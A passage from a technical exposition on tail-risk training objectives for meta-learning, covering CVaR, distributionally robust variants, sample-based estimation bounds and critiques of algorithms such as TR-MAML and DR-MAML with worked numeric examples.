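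In the two-task example, s = 0.2 allows the rare task's probability to grow fivefold, from 5% to 25%. At that share, the mean loss at θ = 0.25 is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, which is the CVaR in the table. ERM would also choose θ = 0.25 if a quarter of the tasks were the rare one. Minimising the CVaR thus amounts to training for the least favourable mix within the limit. For the robot that trains on 5% rough roads and meets 50% in deployment, the share grows tenfold, so protection requires s = 0.1.

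Reweighting cannot protect against a task with zero probability in training, since any multiple of zero is zero. Duchi and Namkoong mention methods based on Wasserstein distances that can include new cases. These methods measure how far the data must move to turn one distribution into another, but they are practical to compute only in restricted settings.

### A guarantee for groups that nobody has named

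The reweighting form also limits the mean loss of any group of tasks with a share of at least s. The proof takes two lines. Let the group have share β ≥ s, let q be the distribution of tasks inside the group and r the distribution outside it:

1. Since p = βq + (1 − β)r and r is never negative, q ≤ p/β ≤ p/s for every task.
2. So q is one of the allowed reweightings, and the group's mean loss E_q[ℓ] is at most the CVaR.

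The argument holds for all sufficiently large groups at once, including overlapping ones and ones that nobody has thought of, because it does not depend on the group's identity. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) stress in *DORO* that the designer only has to know the share of the smallest group that matters. If the designer does not know that share, they can try several tail shares and compare the results on a small labelled set, as Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) did in *Just Train Twice*.

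Smaller groups do not get the same protection. With s = 0.2 the CVaR is 0.1875, but the rare task, which has a share of 0.05, has a loss of 0.5625. If losses cannot be negative, a group with a share β below s can have a mean loss of at most CVaR × s/β, which is 0.75 here. With s = 1 this becomes the mean divided by the group's share, the limit given in the discussion of averages. The guarantee also applies only to a group's average loss, so one task inside a protected group can still have a very high loss.

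For most groups the limit is loose. On the ten-task list, two tasks with losses of 0.1 form a group with a share of 0.2, but the guarantee is only that their mean loss is at most 1.25. Because the groups aren't named, the limit has to hold for the worst possible selection of tasks, even if those tasks have nothing in common except high losses. If some tasks are hard for every model, the CVaR may stay too high for the guarantee to be useful.

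### Other ways to weight the tasks

Several other objectives give more weight to tasks with high losses. A small change in θ changes each objective by a weighted sum of the changes in the individual tasks' losses, so training prioritises the tasks with the largest weights. The table applies these objectives to the ten-task list.

| Objective | Weight on each of the eight tasks with loss 0.1 | Weight on the task with loss 0.5 | Weight on the task with loss 2.0 | Value |
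|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO, two groups | 0.2 for four of them, 0 for the other four | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 |
| χ²-DRO, radius 2 | 0.019 | 0.160 | 0.687 | 1.47 |
| Exponential tilting, t = 2 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.814 | 0.95 |

**The worst-case objective** puts all the weight on the worst task. According to Rockafellar, it is very attractive because it requires knowing only which tasks are possible, not how often they occur. The drawback is that an extremely unlikely task counts as much as an everyday one. Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of its use in meta-learning, where it may produce a very conservative model that guards against a case that almost never happens. The objective also ignores every loss below the maximum, so a model with a loss of 1.9 on all ten tasks would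 score better than the one in the example.

**Group DRO** takes a list of named groups of tasks and minimises the mean loss of the worst group. Tasks inside that group keep their relative probabilities, and all other tasks get no weight. In the table, the task with a loss of 2.0 shares a group with four good tasks, and the task with a loss of 0.5 shares one with the other four. The group means are 0.48 and 0.18, so the first group gets all the weight, and each of its four good tasks gets as much as the task with a loss of 2.0. If every task is its own group, group DRO becomes the worst-case objective, and with a single group it becomes the mean.

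Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, which can be expensive to collect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a toxic comment filter, for which people would have to mark every comment with all the demographic identities it mentions. Group DRO does not protect a group that is missing from the list, or a subgroup that does badly inside a larger group that does well. When the labels are right, however, it is less conservative than the CVaR. The worst half of the ten tasks has a mean loss of 0.56, which is an upper bound on the mean loss of either group but is higher than the worse group's actual 0.48.

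**χ²-DRO** limits the total amount of reweighting instead of the factor for each task. It allows every q for which

½ E_p[(q/p − 1)²] ≤ ρ,

where the radius ρ is a number that the designer chooses. Duchi and Namkoong derive a formula for the resulting objective that resembles the one for the CVaR:

min over η of η + √(1 + 2ρ) × √(E[(ℓ − η)₊²]).

The objective now squares the excess over the threshold η, so a task's weight is its probability times the amount by which its loss exceeds η. Under the CVaR, every task above the threshold gets the same multiple of its probability. In the table, η is about 0.05, which is below all ten losses, so every task keeps some weight.

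As long as no weight falls to zero, the χ² objective equals the mean plus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Rockafellar points out that the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not coherent, which is a reason to use the DRO version even though a standard deviation is easy to compute. With a multiple of 3, the ten-task list scores about 2.04. If the eight small losses fall from 0.1 to 0, the score rises to about 2.06, so the objective penalises an improvement. χ²-DRO avoids this because its weights cannot be negative. At the corresponding radius of 4.5, it puts all the weight on the worst task and gives 2.0 in both cases.

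It can also protect unnamed groups. For groups with a share of at least s, Zhai and colleagues use a radius of ½(1/s − 1)², which is 8 for s = 0.2. This is larger than necessary. If q is never more than p/s, then E_p[(q/p)²] is at most 1/s, so a radius of ½(1/s − 1), which is 2 for s = 0.2, includes every such group. When s is above one half, their radius is the smaller of the two, and the guarantee can fail. Even with a radius of 2, the objective is stricter than the CVaR for the same s. In the two-task example, it allows the rare task's probability to rise to 49% rather than 25%, which gives θ ≈ 0.49.

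The radius is hard to choose because it has no interpretation as simple as a share of tasks. Duchi and Namkoong leave the general question open but suggest two rules of thumb. One is to sort the training data into five groups by the value to be predicted, hold back a fifth of each, and choose the radius with the lowest loss on the worst of the held-back sets. The other is to tune the radius on a small extra dataset from a population known to do worse than average. χ²-DRO also requires the losses to have a finite variance, and like the CVaR it gives extra weight to tasks whose losses are high only because their data are wrong.

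**Exponential tilting** multiplies each task's probability by e^(tℓ) and rescales the results to add up to one. The corresponding objective is the entropic risk,

(1/t) log E[e^(tℓ)].

The entropic risk is close to the mean when t is close to zero, and approaches the maximum as t grows. It has no threshold, so every task keeps some weight, and it is smooth wherever the losses are. It can be written as a DRO objective with a penalty instead of a strict limit, as the highest value of E_q[ℓ] − KL(q, p)/t over all q, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much q differs from p. For a group with share β, this divergence is at most log(1/β), so the group's mean loss is at most the entropic risk plus log(1/β)/t. This bound applies to groups of every size at once. For the worst of the ten tasks, with β = 0.1 and t = 2, it is 0.95 + 1.15 = 2.10, close to the true loss of 2.0.

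Tilting requires no list of groups and no tail share, but the designer has to choose t, and the right value depends on the units of the loss. Measuring the same errors in centimetres instead of metres changes the weights unless the designer adjusts t to match. Of these methods, only the worst-case objective is more sensitive to a single extreme loss. If the worst loss on the list doubles from 2.0 to 4.0, that task's weight under tilting rises from 0.81 to more than 0.99. Under χ²-DRO it rises from 0.69 to 0.70, and under the CVaR it stays at 0.5. With infinitely many tasks, the entropic risk can be infinite even when the mean and the CVaR are finite. Duchi and Namkoong note the same restriction for DRO with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose objective is finite only if the average of e^(tℓ) is finite for some positive t.

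## Estimating the mean and the tail from sampled tasks

The CVaR is harder to estimate from a sample of tasks than the mean, because most of the sampled tasks lie outside the tail.

### Two estimates from one sample

If we draw n tasks independently and keep the model fixed, the sample mean of the losses is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the true mean. Its typical error, the standard error, is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the losses. If losses occur in the proportions of the ten-task list, σ is about 0.57, so a sample of 100 tasks estimates the true mean of 0.33 with a standard error of 0.057. Halving that error takes 400 tasks.

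To estimate the CVaR, sort the n losses and average the highest s·n of them. (If s·n is not a whole number, the last task in the tail counts fractionally.) This is the same as replacing the expectation in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by a sample average and minimising

Ĝ(ξ) = ξ + [(ℓ₁ − ξ)₊ + … + (ℓₙ − ξ)₊]/(sn).

With 100 sampled tasks and s = 0.1, the tail estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. The other 90 losses only help determine where the tail begins.

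For example, suppose the losses follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that the probability of a loss above t is e^(−t). The worst 10% of losses (s = 0.1) then begins at a VaR of 2.30 and has a mean, or CVaR, of 3.30. With n sampled tasks, the standard error of the sample mean is 1/√n. For large samples, the standard error of the estimated CVaR is the standard deviation of (ℓ − VaR)₊ divided by s√n, which is about 4.36/√n here. Estimating the CVaR with the same standard error as the mean therefore takes 19 times as many tasks. Achieving the same percentage error takes only about 1.7 times as many, because the CVaR is larger than the mean.

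The error in the estimated VaR does not appear in this calculation because G is flat at its minimum, so a slightly wrong threshold barely changes its value. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) makes this precise by writing the estimate as the value of Ĝ at the true VaR plus a remainder, and bounding the remainder by a product of two small errors, one in the VaR and one in the share of tasks below it.

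### How large the error can be

A standard error describes typical samples. A concentration bound limits the error on all but a small fraction δ of samples. For losses between 0 and 1, Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, give the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

|estimate − CVaR| ≤ √(3 log(2/δ)/(sn)) + 15 log(2/δ)/(sn).

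The draws must be independent, and n must be at least 25 log(2/δ), which is 93 tasks for 95% confidence. The theorem is about rewards, but it also applies to losses if the reward is set to 1 minus the loss. It holds even when several tasks have the same loss, whereas some earlier bounds required a continuous distribution.

The CVaR bound depends on the number of tasks in the tail, sn, instead of the total number of tasks, n. With 1,000 tasks and s = 0.3, it is about 0.38 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.043 for the mean under Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound. The CVaR bound falls below 1, the largest possible error, only when the tail contains at least 87 tasks, so it is useful for a large test set but not for a training batch. Its rate is more reliable than its constants, because the proof also produces a term √(2 log(2/δ)/(sn)) that is missing from the final statement.

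No estimator can avoid the factor s. Suppose one model has a loss of 1 on a share s of tasks, another has a loss of 1 on a slightly smaller share s − ε, and both have zero loss elsewhere. Their CVaRs are 1 and 1 − ε/s, a gap of g = ε/s. The models differ only in how often they fail, and a failure rate measured on n tasks has a standard error of about √(s/n), so telling them apart takes on the order of s/ε² = 1/(sg²) tasks. Wang, Kallus and Sun use such a pair to prove a lower bound for bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. On the hardest problems, the total shortfall of any algorithm grows in proportion to 1/√s.

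These bounds apply to one model chosen before drawing the sample. If the sampled and true CVaR differ by at most ε for every θ at once, then by the same argument as for ERM, the model with the lowest sampled CVaR has a true CVaR within 2ε of the lowest possible. However, reaching a given ε takes more tasks for CVaR than for the mean.

### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error can be arbitrarily large, so the bound above does not cover it. Prashanth and colleagues first consider light-tailed losses, for which the probability of exceeding t falls at least exponentially in t. The probability that the estimate is off by more than a small ε is then at most 6 exp(−c·n·s²·ε²), where c depends on the distribution. Because this bound contains the square of the tail share s, the guaranteed error grows like 1/s as the tail shrinks, instead of 1/√s. The faster growth may only be a result of the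 method of proof, because the actual error in the exponential example grows like 1/√s. The theorem also requires a continuous distribution, and c depends on how many tasks have losses near the VaR, which we don't know beforehand.

When losses are heavy-tailed, a single very large loss can dominate the tail average. Prashanth and colleagues discard any loss above a limit that rises slowly as more tasks come in. If the losses have a finite variance, the error of this truncated estimate still falls as 1/√n. If only the average of |ℓ|^1.5 is finite, the error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many tasks. Setting the limit requires knowing in advance which moment is finite and an upper bound on its value.

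Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, assume a finite variance and split the sample in two. They use one half only to set the threshold. In the other half, they replace losses below the threshold with zero, take a robust average of the results and divide it by s to estimate the CVaR. One such average is the median of means, which divides the losses into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The error is then proportional to √((1 + log(1/δ))/n), as long as the distribution of losses has neither a jump nor a gap near the VaR. For a plain average with finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives a factor of 1/√δ in place of √(1 + log(1/δ)). At δ = 0.01, these factors are 10 and about 2.4, before constants.

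However, a robust average can defeat the purpose of a tail objective. If an extreme loss falls into only one of several groups, it has little effect on the median. This is desirable if the loss comes from a faulty measurement, but a loss from a rare task on which the model really fails badly looks the same.

### Why small batches underestimate the tail

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on 10% of tasks and 0 on the rest, and we want the CVaR for s = 0.1. The worst tenth consists entirely of failures, so the true CVaR is 1. In a batch of ten tasks, the estimate is the single highest loss. It is 1 if the batch contains at least one failure and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is

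1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

The mean of the same batch has an expected value of exactly 0.1, the true mean.

The sampled CVaR can never be too high on average, whatever the distribution. For any fixed threshold ξ, the expected value of Ĝ(ξ) is G(ξ). But the estimate uses the threshold that makes Ĝ smallest for that particular batch, and the expected minimum is at most the minimum of the expectation:

E[min over ξ of Ĝ(ξ)] ≤ min over ξ of E[Ĝ(ξ)] = CVaR.

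A single batch can still overestimate the CVaR. The inequality concerns only the average over batches.

How quickly the bias shrinks depends on the distribution. The table compares the failure example with the earlier exponential losses, with s = 0.1 in both.

| Batch size | Expected estimate, 10% failures (true CVaR 1) | Expected estimate, exponential losses (true CVaR 3.303) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 2.929 |
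| 100 | 0.881 | 3.258 |
| 1,000 | 0.962 | 3.298 |

For exponential losses, sampling ten times as many tasks cuts the bias to roughly a tenth. In the failure example, it cuts the bias only to about a third, because the failure rate equals the tail share. Batches with too few failures give estimates below 1, and no batch can give an estimate above 1 to offset them.

Averaging over many small batches does not remove the bias. In this example, the average CVaR of a million batches of ten is still about 0.65, whereas the average of their means approaches the true mean. The bias can also reverse a comparison between models. A model with a loss of 0.8 on every task has a CVaR of 0.8, which is better than the true CVaR of 1 for the model with the failures but worse than the 0.65 estimated from batches of ten. The worst task in a batch of ten is outside the true worst tenth 35% of the time, so training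 on it is not quite the same as training on the worst 10% of all tasks.

### Rare tasks that the batch misses

If a type of task has probability 0.01, the chance that a batch of 16 tasks contains none of that type is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. Lv and colleagues used batches of this size to train a model to predict the motion of pendulums, with masses and lengths spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.6. Pendulums in both the heaviest tenth and the longest tenth make up 1% of the tasks, so most batches contained none.

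Suppose the rare type has a loss of 10 and all other tasks have a loss of 0.1. The true mean is 0.199 and the true CVaR for the worst half is 0.298. In 85% of batches, both estimates are 0.1. In a batch with one rare task, the estimated mean is 0.72 and the estimated CVaR is 1.34. Averaged over many batches, both estimates are right, and the rare type gets its proper weight of 1% in the mean and 2% in the CVaR. Training on fresh batches can therefore take account of the rare type under either objective, although the signal is large and comes only occasionally.

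A very small tail share does not work with such batches. With s = 0.01, the true tail consists only of the rare type, which should get all the weight. But the tail of a 16-task batch must contain at least one task. In 85% of batches, the update goes to the worst ordinary task, so the rare type gets only 15% of the weight on average. Applying the worst-case objective batch by batch causes the same problem.

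If the 16 tasks are the entire training set, neither objective can make up for a missing type. It takes 299 sampled tasks to have a 95% chance of including a type that has probability 0.01.

### Smoothing the quantile

DR-MAML's two-stage training loop estimates the VaR in each batch to decide which tasks to train on. It uses the sample quantile, which for 50 tasks and α = 0.7 is the 35th-lowest loss. Lv and colleagues propose a kernel density estimate instead and call the result DR-MAML+. The method centres a bell curve of width h on each sampled loss and averages the curves into a smooth density. The estimated VaR is the point with a fraction α of the area to its left, so it depends on many losses rather than on a single one.

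The table compares the two versions. The ± values give the spread over three to five training runs.

| Test | Sample quantile | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|
| Sine waves from 5 points, error on worst 30% | 1.76 ± 0.02 | 1.65 ± 0.02 |
| Sine waves from 10 points, error on worst 30% | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| Sine waves from 10 points, mean error | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.02 |
| New image tasks, accuracy on worst half | 47.5% ± 0.1 | 48.1% ± 0.1 |
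| Robot navigation, reward on worst half | −28.9 ± 1.2 | −28.4 ± 0.9 |

The clearest gain is the 6% lower tail error on sine waves from five points. With ten points, the tail error hardly changed and the mean error rose. The gain in navigation is smaller than the spread between runs. On images, the two methods performed similarly overall, which Lv and colleagues attribute to the small batches of only four tasks each.

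Lv and colleagues also measured the error of the two quantile estimates directly and found the kernel version more accurate. But they computed the "true" quantile from only 100 sampled tasks. Its standard error is about 0.7 times that of a quantile estimated from 50 tasks, so it is an imprecise reference for judging estimates from the larger batches.

They support the method with a theorem that the kernel estimate exceeds the true VaR by at most the order of h/√(n log n), compared with 1/√n for the sample quantile. This rate cannot hold in general. In large samples, the standard error of the sample quantile is √(α(1 − α)/n)/f, where f is the density of losses at the VaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) proves a matching upper bound of order 1/√n without any condition on how heavy the tail is. As h shrinks to zero, the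 kernel estimate turns into the sample quantile, so their errors must converge. The theorem's bound instead goes to zero, which would mean that 50 tasks are enough to avoid overestimating the VaR at all.

No other estimator can converge faster in general. Suppose two loss distributions differ by a small multiple of 1/√n in the share of tasks below some level. A sample of n tasks is too small to distinguish them reliably, but their quantiles differ by an amount of order 1/√n, so any estimator must be wrong by about that much on one of them.

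The theorem assumes that the kernel, the curve placed on each loss, never falls below some positive constant. No kernel on the whole real line can satisfy this, because the area under it must be 1 and a curve that never falls below a positive constant has infinite area. The Gaussian kernel used in the experiments, for example, falls towards zero. The assumption can hold if losses are limited to between 0 and some maximum L, since the Gaussian kernel's lowest value is then positive. But the bound divides by that value, which makes it more than 600,000 times larger for a kernel width of L/5.

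Smoothing may still reduce the error by a constant factor, which would fit the modest gains in the experiments. The published code uses the SciPy library's default smoothing width, which for 50 tasks is about 0.46 standard deviations of the losses. If the losses are normally distributed and α = 0.7, this smoothing raises the threshold by about 0.05 standard deviations. The random error of the sample quantile is about 0.19 standard deviations, so it could be reasonable to accept a small systematic shift in exchange for less noise.

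Smoothing can also offset some of the downward bias of the CVaR estimate. The sample quantile minimises Ĝ, so any other threshold gives a value of Ĝ at least as high. But if a batch of ten contains no failures, all its losses are zero, and smoothing cannot recover the failures that were not sampled.

### The generalisation bound for tail tasks

Lv and colleagues also give a bound on the true CVaR in terms of the losses on n sampled tasks. Let L be the largest possible loss, V the variance of the losses within the tail, and R̂ the sum of the sampled tail losses divided by n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

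CVaR ≤ R̂ + √(2(αL²/(1 − α) + V) log(1/δ)/n) + 2L log(1/δ)/(3(1 − α)n) + αL/(1 − α).

The second and third terms vanish as n grows, but the last one does not depend on n. It equals L at α = 0.5 and 2.33L at α = 0.7. The CVaR is an average of losses that are at most L, so it cannot exceed L. The bound is therefore true but uninformative when α is 0.5 or higher, however many tasks one samples. Lv and colleagues used α = 0.7 for the sine waves and α = 0.5 for the pendulums, images and navigation.

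The last term is so large because R̂ divides the tail's total loss by n, although the tail contains only about (1 − α)n tasks. R̂ therefore estimates (1 − α) times the CVaR. The last term covers the difference, which the proof overestimates by counting all n tasks as tail tasks. Counting only the actual share would reduce the term to αL. With α = 0.7 and a true CVaR of 0.5L, the bound would then approach 0.85L, which is informative but loose. If one knows the VaR exactly, dividing the tail's total loss by (1 − α)n instead makes the term unnecessary. If one has to estimate the VaR, one can divide all losses by L and apply the concentration bound for losses between 0 and 1.

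Lv and colleagues use their bound to motivate the kernel estimate, arguing that a more accurate VaR gives a more accurate V and so a more reliable bound. But V affects only a term that vanishes as n grows, and the constant term alone makes the bound vacuous at the levels they used, so only the experiments support the kernel estimate.

Their appendix contains a second bound, for MAML, that avoids this problem. If a new task's data are a mixture of the training tasks' data, the new task's expected loss is at most the highest average loss on any training task, plus terms that shrink with more examples per task. This bound depends on the worst training task, not the tail share, so it supports a worst-case objective at least as much as it supports the CVaR. The mixture assumption is also restrictive. Mixing points from sine waves of amplitude 2 and 4 gives points scattered over two curves, not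 a wave of amplitude 3.

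## How models are trained on their worst tasks

Training for the mean draws tasks at random and lowers their average loss. Training for the tail also requires finding the worst tasks, which can change with every update of θ. TR-MAML keeps a weight for each task on a fixed list and raises the weights of tasks with high losses. DR-MAML measures the losses on a fresh batch of tasks and trains on those with the highest losses. Adaptive sampling learns to draw difficult examples more often, and Model Predictive Task Sampling predicts which tasks will be difficult before running the model on them.

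### TR-MAML: a weight for each task

TR-MAML starts from another way of writing the worst-case objective. Give each of the n training tasks a weight qᵢ, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. Let Fᵢ(θ) be the loss on task i after adaptation. The weighted mean of the losses is highest when all the weight is on the worst task, so minimising the worst loss is the same as solving

min over θ of max over q of q₁F₁(θ) + … + qₙFₙ(θ).

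This form is easier to train on, because the weights can change gradually while the identity of the worst task jumps.

The inputs are the list of tasks with some few-shot problems for each, a step size for adaptation, one for θ and one for the weights, a batch size C and a number of iterations T. Collins and colleagues start with equal weights and any θ, and then repeat five steps:

1. Draw C tasks uniformly from the list, and one few-shot problem from each.
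2. Adapt θ to each problem and compute the loss on its query data.
3. Move θ down the gradient of the weighted losses.
4. Raise the weight of each sampled task in proportion to its loss.
5. Replace the weights with the nearest set that is non-negative and adds up to one.

In the two-task example, the losses are θ² and (1 − θ)². Suppose θ starts at 0.05. The weights start at 0.5 each, however rare the second task is. With both tasks in the batch and both step sizes at 0.1, θ moves to 0.14. The fourth step adds about 0.09 to the rare task's weight and almost nothing to the common task's, and the fifth step brings the weights to 0.545 and 0.455. The rare task's weight keeps growing until θ passes 0.5. The common task then has the higher loss, so the weights move back. These swings shrink over time, and the process converges to θ = 0.5 with equal weights, which is the worst-case solution.

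If every Fᵢ is convex, the output is the average of the θs from all iterations. Collins and colleagues measure its quality by the duality gap, which is the worst task's loss under the averaged θ minus the lowest weighted loss any θ could reach under the averaged task weights. The output's worst loss exceeds the lowest attainable worst loss by at most this gap. The expected gap shrinks like 1/√T, the optimal rate for convex problems of this kind, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

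However, adaptation can make a convex loss non-convex. Collins and colleagues give the example of the loss 1/w, which is convex for positive w. After one gradient step of size 1, the loss becomes w²/(w³ + 1), which rises to 0.53 at w ≈ 1.26 and then falls.

For non-convex losses, the output is one θ picked at random from the run, and the guarantee is weaker. The gradient with respect to θ is at most ε, and the weights come within δ of the worst possible ones. This takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ or 1/δ⁵ gradient evaluations, whichever is larger, so halving both ε and δ takes 32 times as many. A small gradient does not mean that θ is close to the best solution.

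The part of the theorem about the weights holds only on average over the random choice of θ. Suppose the run returns one of two models with equal probability. One has a loss of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second, and the other has the reverse. The average loss on each task is then 0.5, and equal weights satisfy the theorem exactly, even though both models have a worst loss of 1.

TR-MAML needs about as much computation per iteration as MAML, because it trains on every task that it evaluates. The only extra work is restoring the weights in the fifth step, which takes on the order of n log n operations and is negligible compared with computing the network's derivatives when n is small.

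A long list of tasks causes other problems. Each iteration updates only C of the n weights from new losses, so most weights are based on old information. The size of the weight updates also varies more as n grows. When n is much larger than C, the convex bound grows roughly in proportion to n, so doubling the list can require four times as many iterations for the same guarantee. A continuous range of tasks can't be listed, so Collins and colleagues divided the amplitudes of their sine waves into intervals.

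### DR-MAML: measure a batch and keep the worst

DR-MAML needs only a source of tasks, a level α, a batch size and two step sizes, one for adaptation and one for updating the starting point θ. Wang and colleagues describe each iteration in two stages. The first adapts the model to every task in a new batch, computes the query losses and estimates the VaR from them. The second updates θ using only the tasks in the worst 1 − α share. After many iterations, the algorithm returns θ.

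Suppose a batch of five tasks has losses of 0.2, 1.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 after adaptation, and α = 0.4. The estimated VaR is 0.3, the second-lowest loss. The update lowers the mean of the three losses above it (0.4, 0.9 and 1.5), which is 0.93. MAML would have lowered the mean of all five, which is 0.66. The next iteration draws five new tasks and does not use these losses.

When the share does not come to a whole number of tasks, it has to be rounded. With five tasks and α = 0.7, the tail should contain 1.5 tasks. Wang and colleagues' printed code rounds this down to one, while Lv and colleagues round it up to two. For the same nominal α, the first version therefore trains on the worst 20% of a batch and the second on the worst 40%.

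The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula counts only losses above a threshold. While the threshold stays fixed, tasks with losses below it do not affect the gradient, so they can be dropped.

The threshold moves as θ changes, so the gradient of the CVaR contains a term for the change in the tail distribution. This term is zero if the losses have a continuous distribution, because tasks enter and leave the tail only at the threshold, where they all have the same loss, and the probability entering equals the probability leaving. Wang and colleagues argue that the term makes the exact gradient intractable, but the practical difficulty is that a batch gives only a rough estimate of the threshold and of the average gradient beyond it.

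For a given batch size, DR-MAML needs less computation than MAML, because it computes the final gradient for only a share 1 − α of the tasks, and sorting the losses adds very little. But to update on the same number of tasks as MAML, it needs more computation, because it has to evaluate 1/(1 − α) times as many, which is twice as many at α = 0.5 and ten times as many at α = 0.9. Each evaluation includes adapting the model to the task. Lv and colleagues compared methods with the same number of updates at α = 0.5, using twice as many tasks for the tail objective, and list the additional time and memory as a limitation.

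### What the improvement theorem requires

Wang and colleagues support the procedure with a theorem. It assumes that losses are bounded and change at a limited rate with θ, and that the distribution of losses has no jumps. Suppose also that in every iteration the estimated VaR is within

λ/(β(1 − α)²)

of the true one, where λ is the step size for θ and β is the highest density of the losses. According to the theorem, the algorithm then finds at least a local optimum of the CVaR.

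This condition can be very strict. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, β is 1, and with λ = 0.001 and α = 0.7 the tolerance is about 0.011. The standard error of a quantile estimated from 50 tasks is about 0.065. Reducing it to 0.011 would take about 1,700 tasks per batch, and even then about a third of the estimates would fall outside the tolerance. At α = 0.99 the tolerance is 10, so any estimate between 0 and 1 meets the condition, because its error can't exceed 1. The condition is probably not the right one, since it places no limit on the estimate when the tail is thinnest.

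The reason lies in the proof, which first derives a tolerance that depends on the size of the average gradient in the tail, then replaces that size with its largest possible value. Wang and colleagues accordingly call the result a necessary condition in their appendix, although they use it as a sufficient one in the theorem.

A more useful condition is that a small step lowers the CVaR as long as the tasks wrongly included or left out by an error in the threshold have a smaller combined gradient than the tasks in both the true and the estimated tail. Early in training, when most of the tail tasks pull θ in the same direction, a rough threshold is good enough. In the example with evenly spread losses, if all gradients were equal, an error of up to about 0.15 in either direction would be safe. Near an optimum, the gradients in the tail cancel out, so no fixed error is small enough to guarantee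 further improvement.

The theorem also uses exact average gradients over all tasks beyond the estimated threshold, while the algorithm averages only over those in its batch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover image classification, where accuracies take only finitely many values and so violate the continuity assumption. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect progress when the tail is estimated well, but it does not guarantee that training with small batches reaches an optimum.

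### DR-MAML as a game between a leader and a follower

Lv and colleagues describe the two stages as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader chooses the tasks with the highest mean loss under the current θ, which together have a probability of 1 − α. The follower then changes θ to lower the mean loss on those tasks. They look for a local equilibrium, where no small change in the leader's choice would increase the loss that remains after the follower's best nearby response.

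The game also gives a rate of convergence. Close to an equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance to it by at most

‖I − λH‖ + λ·β_q·β_h,

provided that this number is below 1. Here H is the curvature of the tail loss in θ, β_h limits how fast the choice of tasks changes with θ, and β_q limits how fast the gradient changes with the choice of tasks. The curvature has to outweigh the movement of the tail. In the two-task example with a tail share of 0.2, the solution is θ = 0.25 and the curvature is 2. The make-up of the tail does not change near that point, so β_h is zero there. With a step size of 0.1, each round therefore cuts the distance to the solution by 20%.

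The tail can also change abruptly when there are few tasks. Suppose two equally likely tasks have losses θ² and (1 − θ)², and the tail is the worst half, so the leader picks a single task. In Lv and colleagues' formulation, the follower then fully minimises that task's loss over θ. Starting from θ = 0, the leader picks the second task and the follower moves to θ = 1. The leader then picks the first task, the follower returns to θ = 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

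After each of the follower's moves, the loss on the chosen task is zero. The sequence of losses that Lv and colleagues use to argue for convergence therefore never rises, but the CVaR is 1 in every round, compared with 0.25 at θ = 0.5. DR-MAML itself avoids this cycle because it takes one small gradient step at a time. With a step size of 0.01 and both tasks in every batch, it would end up within about 0.01 of θ = 0.5. The assumption behind the convergence rate, that the tail changes smoothly with θ, excludes this example.

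### Why the order of the moves matters

Minimising the CVaR is a min-max problem. One chooses θ first, and the worst tail for that θ then determines the result. Lv and colleagues instead write their game as a max-min problem, in which one chooses the tasks first and then θ. Because θ is chosen with the tasks already known, the max-min value is never higher than the min-max value.

The two values are equal under certain conditions, mainly that the losses are convex in θ and that the leader can put fractional weights on tasks. Collins and colleagues rely on this equality in their convex analysis. In the example with two equally likely tasks, the follower's loss is 0 if the leader must pick one task, but 0.25, the same as the min-max value, if the leader puts half the weight on each. Lv and colleagues define the leader's options as sets of tasks with a total probability of exactly 1 − α. They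 state that these options form a convex set, but a mixture of two different sets covers tasks with a total probability above 1 − α, so it is not one of the options.

If the losses are not convex, the values can differ even when the leader can mix. Suppose two tasks have losses √θ and √(1 − θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1. If θ is chosen first, the best choice is θ = 0.5, where both losses are about 0.71. If the leader chooses weights first, the lowest weighted loss is always at θ = 0 or θ = 1, because the weighted sum of the losses bulges upwards. The leader does best with equal weights, which leave the follower with a mean loss of 0.5.

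The max-min value is therefore 0.5 and the min-max value 0.71. The follower's best response to equal weights is θ = 0 or θ = 1, and either one has a loss of 1 on one of the tasks, so someone who cares about the worst task would prefer θ = 0.5. Since the losses of neural networks are generally not convex, an equilibrium of the leader–follower game need not minimise the CVaR.

### Adaptive sampling: learning which examples are hard

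*Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for minimising the CVaR over a fixed training set. The method addresses the high variance of the gradients obtained by applying the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to random batches. With a tail share s, only about a fraction s of the examples in a batch contribute to the gradient, and the formula multiplies their contributions by 1/s. If every example in the tail has gradient g, a single random draw gives g/s with probability s and zero otherwise. The average is g, as it should be, but for s = 0.1 the standard deviation is 3g.

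Curi and colleagues therefore change the probability of drawing each example. They treat training as a game between a learner, which adjusts θ, and a sampler, which sets these probabilities. The sampler's objective is to maximise the average loss, subject to the limit in the reweighting form of the CVaR. If k = sN of the N examples are in the tail, no example may have a probability above 1/k.

The inputs are the N examples, the tail share and two learning rates. All examples start with a weight of 1, and each iteration has four steps:

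1. Draw an example from the sampler's current distribution.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step on it.
3. Compute its loss and divide by the probability of having drawn it.
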